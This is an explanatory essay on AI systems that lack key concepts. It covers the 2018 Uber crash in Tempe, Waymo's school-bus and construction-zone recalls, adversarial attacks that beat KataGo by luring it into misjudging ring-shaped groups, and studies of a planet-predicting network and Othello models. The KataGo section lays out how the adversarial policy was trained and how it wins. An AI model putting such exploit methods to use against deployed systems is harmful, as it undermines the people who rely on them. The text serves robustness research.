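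The errors are still not random, since two rangoli patterns with different colours and shapes can fit different classes. But only someone who already knows that the pictures belong together can see that their labels vary. Checking for varied labels would also be a poor way to detect the errors on the dogs, since most of them would probably be labelled "cat".

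## The 2018 Tempe crash: a pedestrian the car's software could not place

The image classifiers gave many labels to different rangoli pictures, but the software of a test car gave the same woman three labels in under five seconds, none of them "pedestrian". On the night of March 18, 2018, Elaine Herzberg, 49, was pushing a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk, when the car hit her at 39 mph and killed her. The car was a Volvo XC90 that the ride-hailing company Uber had fitted with its own driving software.

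The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the crash from data that Uber supplied. Its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), lists the software's labels and forecasts almost moment by moment, so readers can see where the error arose.

### From a label to a forecast

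The car had a lidar, which measures distance with laser light, as well as eight radars and eleven cameras. The software combined their data to detect objects and label each one as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicycle or "other", meaning unknown. Unlike some classifiers, it therefore did not have to assign every object to a known class.

The software then forecast where each object would go from its tracking history, meaning the places where the sensors had already detected it, and from a goal that came with its label. A vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane generally got the goal of moving along that lane. An object labelled "other" had no goal, so the software treated it as stationary and ignored it unless it was directly in the car's path. Pedestrians away from a crosswalk had no explicit goal either, but the software could still forecast a crossing from their observed movement if it kept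 labelling them as pedestrians.

Whenever an object's label changed, the software stopped using its earlier positions and made a new forecast as if it had just appeared.

### The last 5.6 seconds

The car was travelling in the right-hand lane at about 44 mph, and Herzberg was crossing from its left. Radar first detected her when she was about 350 feet (107 metres) ahead.

| Seconds before impact | Label | Forecast |
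|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None; not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Other | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Moving along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternately vehicle and other | Alternately standing still and moving along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Moving along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Standing still, partly in the car's path |
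| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's own lane, fully in its path |

When the software forecast that Herzberg would stand still, it was mainly because it had discarded her earlier positions. Suppose a man is 6 metres to the left of a car's path and walks towards it at 1.5 metres per second. Half a second later he is 5.25 metres away. Software can use these two positions to calculate his speed and forecast that he will reach the car's path in another 3.5 seconds. If it discards the earlier position, it cannot calculate his speed, and it may forecast that he will stay 5.25 metres away. Herzberg's label changed so often that the software repeatedly lost the evidence that she was walking.

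The forecasts of movement along the next lane came from the assumed goals. Whenever a "vehicle" or "bicycle" label lasted long enough for the software to build up some history, the forecast switched from standing still to following the lane. The "bicycle" label that appeared at 2.6 seconds lasted more than a second, long enough for a person walking at a normal pace to move well over a metre sideways, but the software still forecast that she would follow the lane. A longer history might have corrected this, but the record suggests that the assumed goal could outweigh at least a second of contrary evidence.

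At 1.5 seconds before impact, the label changed to "other" again, and the software planned to steer to the right of what it treated as a stationary object. Herzberg was walking in that direction, so by 1.2 seconds the plan no longer worked, and the software registered an emergency for the first time.

The published data include no confidence scores, so they don't show how strongly the software favoured any label. But the car kept its speed almost unchanged, apart from slowing slightly for a planned right turn, and the software reported no fault during the trip. The rapid changes of label were a sign that none of the labels fitted well, yet their only effect on the forecast was to erase useful evidence. The "other" label didn't help either, because such a label makes a system safer only if later steps treat an unknown object with caution, and this software predicted that the object would stay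 where it was.

### What exactly was missing

Many news reports gave a simpler explanation when the NTSB released its documents in November 2019. *The Self-Driving Uber That Killed a Pedestrian in 2018* (Beene and Levin, 2019) reported that Uber had not programmed the car to recognise and react to jaywalkers. IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude* made the stronger claim that the software could not label an object a pedestrian unless that object was near a crosswalk.

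The NTSB's own wording suggested this reading. In both the *Vehicle Automation Report* and the final report, investigators wrote that the software never classified Herzberg as a pedestrian because she was crossing where there was no crosswalk. But both reports also describe a rule for handling pedestrians away from crosswalks, which the software would not have needed if it could never label anyone a pedestrian there. The analysis in the final report explains more clearly that the software could identify pedestrians but would not assign them the goal of jaywalking.

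The missing concept was therefore a pedestrian's intention to cross away from a crosswalk. The software's list of possible goals didn't include it, although the sensors had recorded the movement that revealed it. The failure to label Herzberg a pedestrian was a separate classification error. The NTSB doesn't identify its cause, and says only that identifying objects is difficult for any automated driving system. The bicycle may have contributed, since a person walking beside one looks partly like a cyclist.

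The software might have forecast the crossing if it had made only one of the two errors. If it had consistently labelled the woman a pedestrian, it could have forecast her path from her movement, even without a suitable goal. If it had kept her tracking history and given it more weight than the assumed goals, it might have forecast her path despite the wrong labels. The rules on goals and history were design decisions, so Uber's engineers could change them without waiting for a better classifier.

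### One second without braking

Another design decision took effect 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had capped automatic braking at a deceleration of 7 metres per second squared (about 0.71 g), and had capped the increase in deceleration at 5 metres per second squared each second. If avoiding a collision required more than this, the software held back its braking for one second. During this "action suppression", the software checked whether the danger was real and looked for another path. Uber said it wanted to prevent violent manoeuvres in response to false alarms. The operator was supposed to take over during that second, but the software gave no alert when it began.

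When the second ended, braking within the limits could not prevent the collision. In that situation, the software was designed to sound an alert and slow the car gradually, not to brake as hard as it could to soften the impact. The alert came 0.2 seconds before the car hit Herzberg.

This rule made the crash worse, but removing it probably would not have prevented the collision. Braking that builds up at the permitted rate for 1.2 seconds reduces a car's speed by ½ × 5 × 1.2² = 3.6 metres per second, or about 8 mph. The car was going 43 mph when the suppression began, so it would still have hit her at roughly 35 mph. Because of the wrong forecasts, the car had already lost more than four seconds in which gentler braking could have prevented the collision.

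### What the video seemed to show

Tempe police released dashcam footage three days after the crash, according to a caption in Daily Sabah's *Uber's self-driving software wasn't aware of jaywalkers* (2019). Herzberg becomes visible in the footage only about two seconds before the impact, shoes first. Anyone who saw only this video could easily conclude that she had stepped out of the dark too late for anyone to react.

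The sensor data contradict that impression, because the radar had detected her 3.6 seconds before she appeared in the video. NTSB investigators who visited the site at the same time of night also found that visibility was considerably better than in the video.

The police tested visibility four days after the crash. One officer, in dark clothes and holding a bicycle, stood at points along Herzberg's likely path while another drove the crashed car towards the site. The driver could see the officer from 637 feet away, but had an easier task than the operator, since the car was moving at only 5 mph and the driver presumably knew what to look for. The investigators therefore also used the recorded positions to check the line of sight from the driver's seat, and found that nothing had blocked the operator's view of Herzberg from the moment the radar detected her. They concluded that an attentive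 operator would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and start braking in time.

The operator told investigators that she had put her personal phone in her purse and was attending to the car's tablet just before the crash. But the tablet's records show that she had not used it in the 19 minutes before the crash, and streaming service records show that her account was playing a television show throughout the trip. Footage from a camera facing her shows that she was looking down towards the bottom of the centre console for 34% of the time the car was moving. She looked down about six seconds before the impact and looked up again about one second before it.

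### The probable cause

The NTSB determined that the probable cause of the crash was that the operator, distracted by her phone, failed to monitor the road and the driving software. It listed three contributing failures by Uber, all of which it attributed to an inadequate safety culture: poor assessment of safety risks, ineffective oversight of operators and failure to guard against complacency. It also listed Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing, as contributing factors.

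The findings on Uber show that the company knew about jaywalking, the concept its software lacked. Its test cars had driven this route about 50,000 times, and operators told investigators that they routinely met jaywalkers. Uber used motorised dummies to train operators to watch for people crossing away from crosswalks. It relied on the operators to handle jaywalkers, but about five months before the crash it cut their number from two per car to one, and supervisors rarely reviewed the videos that would have shown an operator using a phone.

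Uber had also disabled the Volvo's own collision warning and emergency braking during automated driving. Uber's radars used the same frequencies as Volvo's, and the brakes had no mechanism for prioritising one system's commands over the other's. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements. The car's emergency braking avoided the collision in 17 of them and reduced the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. Volvo's simulation assumed perfect sensors, but in track tests by Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organisation, a standard XC90 also avoided a dummy pushing a bicycle or hit it at a much lower speed.

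In *Death By Uber 4*, Marc Green argues that dozens of uneventful trips on the same route inevitably made the operator less vigilant, and he calls it inexplicable that the NTSB named her as the probable cause and Uber only as a contributor. The NTSB's own finding that people are very poor at monitoring automation for failures supports his criticism. A more attentive operator could probably have saved Herzberg, but the gap in the software would have remained.

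### What Uber changed

Uber stopped testing on public roads the day after the crash. When it resumed in December 2018, the software kept an object's earlier positions even if the label changed, and it could predict that a pedestrian might cross away from a crosswalk. Uber also removed the one-second suppression, allowed emergency braking even when it could only reduce the severity of an impact, and let braking build up four times as fast. If the maximum deceleration stayed the same, 1.2 seconds of braking would now reduce a car's speed by about 16 mph, twice as much as before, but would not have stopped a car travelling at 43 mph.

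Uber put a second operator back in each car, added a system that sounds a chime when the operator looks away for several seconds, and left Volvo's emergency braking switched on. It limited tests to a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh at speeds of up to 25 mph. Uber reported that removing the suppression did not increase false alarms at those speeds, but this doesn't show whether the same would be true at 45 mph.

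At the NTSB's request, Uber ran the sensor data from the crash through a September 2018 version of its software. The new version labelled Herzberg a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original time of impact, at a distance of about 88 metres. It correctly forecast that she would cross the car's path, and it started braking more than four seconds before the impact, early enough to have prevented it.

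The result is encouraging, but it does not show which change produced it. The NTSB notes that the new version included changes beyond those it listed. At least one of these probably improved the classifier, because neither a new goal nor a longer history would alone explain why the software now recognised her as a pedestrian. Testing the changes one at a time, starting with the old labels and the new rule on history, would have been more informative.

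### School buses and closed lanes

Two recalls by Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-car company, involve a similar confusion between an unusual situation and a familiar one. Waymo's cars have a feature that moves them out of the way of buses and other priority vehicles. This is normally helpful, but when a school bus stops with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out, other vehicles have to stay where they are so that children can cross.

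In August 2025, Waymo released software with a new method for predicting other road users' intentions. According to *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, some cars then stopped or slowed for a school bus, wrongly determined that they might be in its way, and drove on while its signals were still active. Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations related to this behaviour and no collisions. It recalled 3,067 vehicles and updated all of them in November 2025 so that getting out of a vehicle's way no longer took priority over waiting for a school bus.

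These cars had started to yield to the stopped school bus, so they did not simply lack the concept of one. They wrongly predicted what the bus was about to do, and a faulty rule let that prediction override the reason for stopping. As in Tempe, changing the rule was a more direct remedy than teaching the software to recognise the object better.

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) describes the other, less clear case, in which Waymo cars entered closed freeway construction zones and drove through them at speed. In April 2026, six cars in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs. In May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones that marked a closed lane. Waymo explained that the software had put too much weight on avoiding other freeway hazards, had not recognised the construction zone, or both. This leaves open whether the software failed to represent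 the closure or represented it but gave it too little weight.

Waymo began updating the software on June 16, according to *Software may allow vehicle to enter and drive in freeway construction zones* (2026). The update did not solve the problem. *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026) reports at least eight similar incidents between October 1 and November 6, citing a later recall notice. Waymo released another update on November 6, but a few days later three more cars entered lanes marked as closed with cones. On November 19, the company filed two new recalls, one for closed freeway lanes and one for intersections where people direct traffic by hand. Its cars had failed to stay stopped for police hand signals, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026).

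## Go programs that misjudge ring-shaped groups

KataGo, the strongest publicly available program for the board game Go, had a weakness that nobody is known to have exploited in the program's first three years, although many enthusiasts and professionals used it. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) found the weakness by training a second program to beat KataGo. That program won more than 97% of its games by getting KataGo to build a large ring of stones and then capturing the ring.

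### Groups, liberties and capture

In Go, two players, Black and White, take turns placing stones on the empty points of a grid, usually 19 by 19. The stones never move. Stones of one colour that are next to each other along the lines form a group, and the empty points next to a group are its liberties. A single stone in the middle of an empty board has four liberties. A player who fills the last liberty of an opposing group captures it and removes its stones. Whoever controls more of the board at the end wins.

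Many fights are races between two groups that have trapped each other. The group with more liberties usually survives, because its owner can fill the other group's liberties first. A group is permanently safe if it encloses two separate empty spaces, called eyes, since the opponent cannot fill both at once.

### How the attack works

KataGo combines a neural network with a search. Given a position, the network suggests promising moves and estimates each player's chance of winning. The search plays out some of those moves, applies the network to the resulting positions and revises the estimate. Programmers measure the amount of search in visits, roughly the number of positions examined per move. KataGo learned by playing against itself.

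Wang and colleagues trained their program, the adversary, only on games against fixed copies of KataGo. The adversary could run KataGo's network on any position to predict its replies, but it had no access to the network's weights. The first adversary got KataGo's network to pass too early, which ended the game while KataGo was behind on points. After the researchers added a rule against early passing, that adversary lost all 1,000 games. They then trained another adversary against the protected version, and it exploited KataGo's misjudgment of ring-shaped groups. Training this adversary took about 14% as much computing as training KataGo.

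In a typical game, the adversary gets KataGo to surround a small group with a long loop of stones. The adversary also surrounds the loop from outside and gradually fills its liberties, and KataGo fails to save the loop in time. With 4,096 visits per move, KataGo is much stronger than any human, but the adversary, which even amateurs beat, won 97.3% of 1,000 games against it. With 10 million visits, which take over an hour per move on high-end home hardware, KataGo lost 72% of 50 games.

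For most of a typical game, KataGo estimated its chance of winning at over 99%. The estimate often dropped sharply only one move before the adversary captured the ring. In some games it rose and fell by large amounts before settling on a loss. The adversary's own estimates were less confident and changed more slowly.

More search made KataGo harder to beat but did not remove the weakness. The search evaluates future positions with the same network, so it can repeat the network's mistake unless it looks far enough ahead to reach the capture.

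The attack works even when the exact moves vary. A Go expert on the team studied the adversary's games and then, without a computer's help, won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. He even won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, a very large advantage. The adversary also won 6.1% of its games against another superhuman program, Leela Zero, and 3.5% against a third, ELF OpenGo, without training against either.

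### Why ordinary games did not reveal it

KataGo's developer, David Wu, discussed the attack in 2023 in comments on the forum post *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*. He estimated that large rings that aren't already safe for some other reason occur in fewer than 0.1% of games. A test of 1,000 ordinary games would therefore include at most about one game with such a ring, and KataGo could lose every game of this kind without a noticeable change in its win rate.

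An adversary trained to win can make the rare situation happen repeatedly. Unlike the tools that searched for hidden groups of X-rays, it doesn't need a representation in which the failures cluster together, because the result of each game shows whether the attack worked. This makes adversarial search well suited to finding missing concepts, at least where a computer can score the outcome. But once an adversary has found one weakness that wins, its training does little to push it toward another. Wang and colleagues found the weakness with ring-shaped groups only after they had blocked the passing trick. People also had to study the games to find what the losses had in common.

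### Counting liberties around a ring

Wu's explanation starts from the design of KataGo's network, which is mainly convolutional. Each convolutional layer combines the numbers at every point on the board with those at its immediate neighbours, so information has to cross the board in small steps. Wu suggests that the network counts liberties by passing running totals along a group. At each stone, it adds that stone's liberties to the total arriving from one side and passes the result to the next stone on the other side.

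Three stones in a row on an otherwise empty board have eight liberties, because the end stones each touch three empty points and the middle one touches two. The left stone passes on 3, the middle stone adds its 2 and passes on 5, and the right stone adds its 3 to get 8. The middle stone receives 3 from each side and adds its own 2, which also makes 8. Further layers don't change these totals, because nothing new enters at the ends. The method also works for branching groups, since there is only one route between any two stones and each liberty arrives once.

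Suppose 16 black stones form a square ring, five to a side, numbered clockwise from the top left corner. White stones occupy every point next to the ring, inside and outside, except for three empty points outside it, next to stones 3, 8 and 14, so the ring has three liberties.

Stone 1 has no liberties of its own and receives totals from both directions. After 16 steps, each total has gone all the way around the ring and includes all three liberties, so stone 1 adds 3 and 3 to get 6. After 32 steps, each total has gone around twice and the count is 12. The ring should lose a race against a white group with five liberties, but a network that counts 6 or 12 will predict that the ring wins.

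If a white stone replaces stone 9, the ring becomes a bent chain with the same three liberties. Stone 1 now receives 1 from one side and 2 from the other, so its count is 3 and stays at 3 however many layers follow.

To count correctly around a ring, the network would have to track where each liberty came from or which stones a total had already passed through. Wu argues that this is harder to learn and uses more of the network's capacity, while the simple method works in more than 99.9% of games. Small rings, such as the stones around a one-point eye, cause no trouble because they are very common and a few layers can recognise the whole shape.

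### How well the explanation fits

This is a hypothesis about what the network computes, and Wu put his confidence in its broad outline at over 70%. His best evidence comes from editing positions. When he broke the ring but kept the group inside it surrounded, KataGo's misjudgement disappeared. The misjudgement did not depend on whether most of the ring's liberties were inside or outside. Wu found that Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and MiniGo also badly misjudged rings.

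Wang and colleagues compared the network's activity on two positions that differed by a single stone, which determined whether the ring was closed or broken. The activity was fairly similar up to layer 25, but in layer 26 a few channels (sets of numbers that the network computes for every point) differed strongly. Training on ring positions changed the same channels in a similar way. This shows where the network responds to a closed ring, but not that those channels count liberties. Training probes to read the count at each layer would test this more directly, by showing whether the count keeps rising around a ring. In the same forum discussion that Wu took part in, a researcher who had studied Leela Zero's network reported that a group working on a problem related to liberty counting "didn't get very far".

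Wu gave another possible reason in Go Magic's *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, an interview published in March 2026. Some eyes are false, meaning that the opponent can eventually force the owner to fill them in. Players often check the four points diagonal to an eye. If the opponent controls at least two, the eye is usually false because the stones around it are not securely connected. In a ring-shaped group, those stones may be connected through the rest of the ring, which can make the eye real. A network that learned the usual rule would misjudge such an eye as false.

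The two explanations are compatible, since both involve a rule that works for ordinary groups and fails when a group links back to itself. But they predict different mistakes. Counting liberties twice makes the ring look too strong, while mistaking its real eyes for false ones makes it look too weak. The attack relies on KataGo overestimating its ring, which fits the liberty explanation better. Wu said in the interview that people are not entirely sure why networks make these mistakes.

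### Training on rings

In December 2022, KataGo began starting 0.08% of its self-play training games from positions with ring-shaped groups. The share later rose to a few tenths of a percent. The change seemed to work at first, as the original adversary lost all 50 of its games against a May 2023 network that used only 32 visits. But after Wang and colleagues trained the adversary further against the updated networks, it won 47% of 400 games against the May 2023 network at 4,096 visits, again by using ring-shaped groups.

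In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) then attacked later KataGo networks and also tried two repairs of their own. The table shows how often newly trained ring attacks won.

| Network attacked | Repair | Visits per move | Attack's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, May 2023 | Training on ring positions | 4,096 | 47% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | More training on ring positions | 4,096 | 65% |
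| KataGo, May 2024 | Further training, with positions from newer attacks | 65,536 | 56% |
| Tseng and colleagues' retrained KataGo | Nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| Tseng and colleagues' vision transformer | A different kind of network | 65,536 | 78% |

These percentages can't be used to rank the repairs, because the attacks had different amounts of training and the defenders did not all use the same amount of search.

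In the repeated rounds, the researchers alternated between training KataGo against the latest attack and training the attack against the improved KataGo. In each round, 18% of KataGo's training games were against the latest attack, a much larger share than in the official training. KataGo quickly learned to beat each attack more than 95% of the time at 256 visits. Yet the final attack, trained with about a quarter as much computing as the defence, still won 42% of its games at 65,536 visits.

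Tseng and colleagues also trained a separate adversary against the final network, without giving it access to the earlier rounds. It won 81% of games at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096. The original adversary had kept winning at much higher visit counts, so the repair had given KataGo some protection.

The successive attacks varied the ring's size, its location and the arrangement of stones inside it. Tseng and colleagues report that people find these differences subtle and can defend against all the versions about equally well. Learning to handle one version did not reliably help the network with the next, which is the main limit of repairing it by adding examples.

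In an interview, Wu explained why it takes so long to run out of new examples. Ring positions vary in the number of liberties on each side, which liberties the groups share, the size of the eyes, how many groups are fighting and much else. Just six such properties with four possible values each would give 4⁶ = 4,096 combinations. Training on many of these can make most positions safe but still leave some that an adversary can find.

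Tseng and colleagues also found a weakness that does not involve ring-shaped groups. Their "gift" attack won 91% of games against KataGo's December 2023 network at 512 visits, though it did less well against more search. In this attack, KataGo gives away two stones for no benefit, and a rule against repeating an earlier position then stops it from recapturing. KataGo makes this mistake even though the network's input marks the moves that the rule forbids.

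### Replacing the convolutional network

Tseng and colleagues tested whether convolution was the cause by training a vision transformer entirely on games against itself. Each layer of a transformer lets every point use information from any other point directly, so totals do not have to pass from stone to stone. They estimated that their transformer reached the level of top human players at 32,768 visits, and it won two of three games against professionals.

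A new ring attack still beat the transformer in 78% of games at twice that amount of search. The original adversary, trained only against KataGo, also won 2.5% of games against the transformer at 512 visits. The transformer misjudged rings even on 11-by-11 boards.

Tseng and colleagues conclude that convolution does not cause the weakness and suggest that self-play training may. A program that plays only itself may settle on a way of judging groups that its opponent never challenges. The researchers do not rule out that a much deeper transformer would solve the problem. Their result is evidence that the error does not require convolution, but it does not refute the other half of Wu's explanation, that large rings are too rare for a network to learn a better rule. It also does not show how KataGo's own network makes the mistake, since two kinds of network could reach similar errors in different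 ways.

Ju, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, had better results with a network that alternates between convolutional and transformer layers. They trained this network and a purely convolutional one on a million human games, then played each network against the original adversary 30 times from each of 24 positions that already contained a ring. The adversary beat the convolutional network in 70.44% of games and the mixed network in 23.91%.

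Ju and colleagues also had the networks predict who would own the ring's stones at the end, on a scale from −1 for White to 1 for Black. The mean squared error fell from 2.58 to 1.07, so the mixed network was confidently wrong much less often. It still did no better on this measure than a network that answered 0 for every stone, which would score 1. The researchers did not train a new adversary against the mixed network. KataGo's repaired networks had also resisted the old adversary, but new adversaries then beat them.

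### KataGo in 2025 and 2026

In the March 2026 interview, Wu said KataGo now correctly evaluates the vast majority of the ring positions it used to misjudge. He still considers the problem unsolved, because nobody knows how to make a network handle such positions reliably.

KataGo announced its first official release with transformer support in July 2026 and added transformers to its main training run in August. Its strongest reliably rated network is now a transformer, though according to a September update, training problems are probably still holding the transformers back. KataGo's training website calculates ratings from games between KataGo networks and gives no results against ring attacks. Since large rings are rare in those games, a higher rating does not show that a network judges them better. The earlier vision transformer had the same problem with rings, so the change of design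 may not have fixed it.

Shin Jinseo, the world's top player, also beat the 2026 program in normal play, winning a match 2–1 that year with a two-stone handicap, worth about 18 points. In an interview with Lantz in *go lives* (2026), the Go teacher Nate Morse credits Shin's accurate calculation and, in one game, an opening sequence Shin had memorised. Morse also says that the people who work on KataGo welcome positions it misreads so that they can train it on them. They used the same kind of repair for rings, and it depends on someone finding each mistake.

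### Missing or miscounted?

Tseng and colleagues write that the best Go programs "fail to represent a feature" that amateurs learn easily, the ring shape. The comparison by Wang and colleagues complicates this, because KataGo's internal activity changed when a single stone closed the ring. But a wrong liberty count could cause that change. If the network counts three liberties for the broken ring and twelve for the closed one, its activity will differ between the two positions even if nothing in it represents the ring shape.

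KataGo receives the whole board as input and can evidently judge liberties in most positions. If Wu is right, it has the concept of a liberty but miscounts because it lacks the narrower concept of a liberty it has already counted. The failed repairs support the idea that something general is missing. A network that had learned how closing a loop affects a group should also handle rings of other sizes or with other stones inside. The repaired networks often failed on these, and seem to have learned about many particular rings instead.

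An amateur weaker than KataGo can trace a ring with a finger, count each empty point once and stop on returning to the start. A superhuman rating measures how often a program wins against the opponents it meets, so a program with such a rating can still lack an idea that beginners have.

Wu points out that ring-shaped groups can fool people too, especially the "two-headed dragon", which lives with two eyes that both look false. But most people understand the idea after an explanation and a few examples. The robot arm with FLEX could gain a feature from one typed sentence, whereas KataGo's developers have to supply more positions.

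## A planet predictor with no usable notion of distance or force

KataGo's trouble with rings would eventually have shown up in ordinary games, though only in about one in a thousand. A missing concept can also have no visible effect on the task a system was trained for. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a neural network to predict where planets go next, and it did so almost perfectly. When they trained it further to predict the gravitational force on each planet, its predictions followed no recognisable law.

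In the early 17th century, Johannes Kepler found that each planet moves in an ellipse with the sun at one focus. His geometry predicted the planets' positions very well but didn't explain them, and it was of no use for other problems. Isaac Newton later derived the ellipses from general laws of motion and gravity. Vafa and colleagues modeled their experiment on this history, asking whether a network that predicts orbits as well as Kepler did has also learned something like Newton's laws.

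### Predicting the next position

The training data came from ten million simulated solar systems, each with a star and up to ten planets. Each record listed the positions of the star and planets at regular intervals of either a week or six months. A transformer with 109 million parameters learned to predict the next position in each record. It received no masses, velocities or forces.

The network's predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in the true values (an R² above 0.9999) on solar systems that were not in its training data. Its average squared error one step ahead was about 6,000 times smaller than that of a rule that leaves each planet where it is. A hundred steps ahead, it was still about 1,000 times smaller.

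### Five laws of gravity

Newton's law gives the force between a planet and its star as

F = G m₁m₂/r²,

where m₁ is the planet's mass, m₂ the star's mass, r the distance between them and G a constant. If the distance doubles, the force falls to a quarter. A network that had organised its data in Newton's terms should need only a few examples to predict force, because the force follows from quantities it would already represent.

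Vafa and colleagues first tested the network on our solar system. They gave it the true force at 1% of the points on each orbit and trained it to predict the force at the rest, but its predictions were poor.

They then trained it to predict the strength of the force in 9,000 simulated systems and tested it on 1,000 others. They made the test fairly easy by supplying two known forces from every test orbit and using only test points that closely resembled the training points. Finally, they used symbolic regression, which builds formulas out of simple operations, such as multiplication and sines, and searches for one that matches a set of numbers. They ran it on five random samples of the predictions, calling each sample a galaxy, and got five different formulas. Here are two of them.

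| Source | Force law |
|---|---|
| Newton | F ∝ m₁m₂/r² |
| Network, second sample | F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 m₁)) |
| Network, fourth sample | F ∝ sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁) |

The second sample's formula contains neither the distance nor the star's mass. It hardly depends on the planet's mass either, since the simulated planets had at most a thousandth of the sun's mass. The formula gives about 0.54 for all of them, so every planet would feel nearly the same force at any distance. In the fourth sample's formula, the force rises and falls as the planet moves away from the star, and it is negative half the time. For a planet with a ten-thousandth of the sun's mass, changing the mass by 0.03% reverses the force's sign.

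The search could find the right answer. When Vafa and colleagues gave a very simple predictor the true masses, positions and velocities, the search recovered Newton's law from all five samples. However, I would not read the five formulas it found for the network as five laws stored there. A search of this kind always returns some formula, and if the predictions follow no simple rule, it may return a different one for each sample.

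 The safer conclusion is that no single law describes its answers.

The comparison is also slightly uneven because the simple predictor received the planet's mass directly, while the network could learn it only from the two known forces per orbit. A planet is so much lighter than its star that its mass has almost no effect on its orbit. But this cannot explain the poor results for our own solar system, where the researchers had rescaled the forces so that the planets' masses made no difference. They also trained a network on pairs of bodies with similar masses. Its formula, F ∝ m₁/e^r, was still wrong, although in this one the force does weaken with distance.

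The language models o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro did poorly on a smaller version of the test. Each received 450 positions of a planet and the force at ten of them, without being told that the ten values were forces. The formulas that fitted their answers were simpler than the network's but also wrong, even though the models' training text included plenty of physics.

The study measured the planet network's errors but not its confidence. The network outputs a force with no probability attached, so the experiment doesn't show whether a measure of uncertainty would have flagged the errors.

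### The inductive bias probe

A network might fail on a single quantity such as force for some incidental reason, so Vafa and colleagues developed a more general test, the inductive bias probe. A learner's inductive bias is its tendency to prefer some rules over others when its examples fit many rules equally well. The probe tests for this tendency by training the network on many small invented tasks.

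1. *Choose the state.* The researchers decide which facts about an input should matter. For an orbit, these are the masses, relative positions and relative velocities. For a board game, they are the contents of the board.
2. *Invent tasks.* In the simplest version, a program flips a coin for each state and gives every input in that state the label 0 or 1. The labels mean nothing, but they depend only on the state.
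3. *Train copies.* A separate copy of the network learns each task from about 100 examples. Vafa and colleagues used 100 tasks.
4. *Compare answers.* All the copies label the same new inputs. Two inputs in the same state should get the same label in every task. Two inputs in different states should often get different labels, because the coin flips were independent.

One test case is a walker on a line of five positions, starting at the first. The moves "right" and "right, right, left" both end at the second position. A network that tracks position should give these two sequences the same label in every task, while one that responds to the number of moves may label them differently.

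The probe gives two scores, one for treating equal states alike and one for telling different states apart. Both are needed because a network that gives every input the same label scores perfectly on the first and fails the second. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative, a transformer trained on the five-position walk scored 0.48 and 0.68, although the next move it ranked highest was always legal. An LSTM, an older design that reads a sequence one step at a time, scored 0.78 and 0.92.

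Orbits vary continuously, so the researchers used random weighted sums of the state's quantities as the invented tasks. They compared the network with a model that received the true state. The network often gave similar answers for orbits in very different states, and different answers for orbits in nearly the same state.

### Othello: the legal moves without the board

In Othello, two players take turns placing tiles on an 8-by-8 board. Each move has to trap some of the opponent's tiles, which then change colour. Researchers often train networks on lists of moves that never show the board, then check whether the networks have worked out the board themselves.

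Earlier results suggested that they do. *Emergent World Representations* (2022) reports that a non-linear probe could read the board accurately from such a network. Linear probes, which can only compute a weighted sum of the network's internal numbers, did poorly. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) traced this to the choice of labels. The network records whether a tile belongs to the player about to move or to the opponent, but the earlier probes were trained to classify tiles as black or white.

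Suppose the network stores +1 for a tile of the player to move and −1 for an opponent's tile. A black tile is then +1 on Black's turn and −1 on White's. To recover the tile's colour, a probe has to multiply this number by another that records whose turn it is. A linear probe can't do this because it only computes a weighted sum of its inputs, but it works well when the labels are "mine" and "yours" instead of "black" and "white". A failed probe may therefore mean only that the researchers looked for the concept in the wrong form. The inductive bias probe avoids this problem because it depends only on which inputs share a state, however the network encodes it.

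The results on Othello were less favourable. A transformer trained on millions of games chose a legal move 99.9% of the time, but it scored 0.70 for treating identical boards alike and 0.62 for telling different boards apart. A transformer with no Othello training scored 0.71 and 0.84, so learning to predict moves had not made the network more inclined to generalise by board.

To see what the networks used instead, Vafa and colleagues trained one to output the whole board. Many of its boards had errors, but these often allowed the same legal moves as the true board. The network had recovered enough of the board to work out the legal moves, which is all its original training required. The probe's scores fit this explanation, since all five kinds of network were worse at telling two boards apart if the boards allowed the same moves. The transformer scored 0.46 on such pairs and 0.63 on pairs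 with different legal moves.

The partial board was still useful. After further training to identify which colour had more tiles, the transformer first trained on games was right 95.6% of the time, compared with 75.4% for one without that training.

### Seven thousand unrelated tokens

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) found that the planet network probably fails because of the way it receives positions. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate, which runs from −50 to 50 astronomical units (AU, the distance from the earth to the sun), into 7,000 equal bins. Each bin is about 0.014 AU wide, or two million kilometres. The network treats each bin as a token, as a language model treats a piece of a word, and looks up a list of 768 numbers for it.

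These lists start out random. A planet at x = 1.01 AU falls into bin 3570, one at 1.02 AU into bin 3571 and one at −30 AU into bin 1400. Before training, the lists for bins 3570 and 3571 are no more alike than those for 3570 and 1400. Converting coordinates to tokens discards the information about which bins are neighbours, so the network has to learn it from examples.

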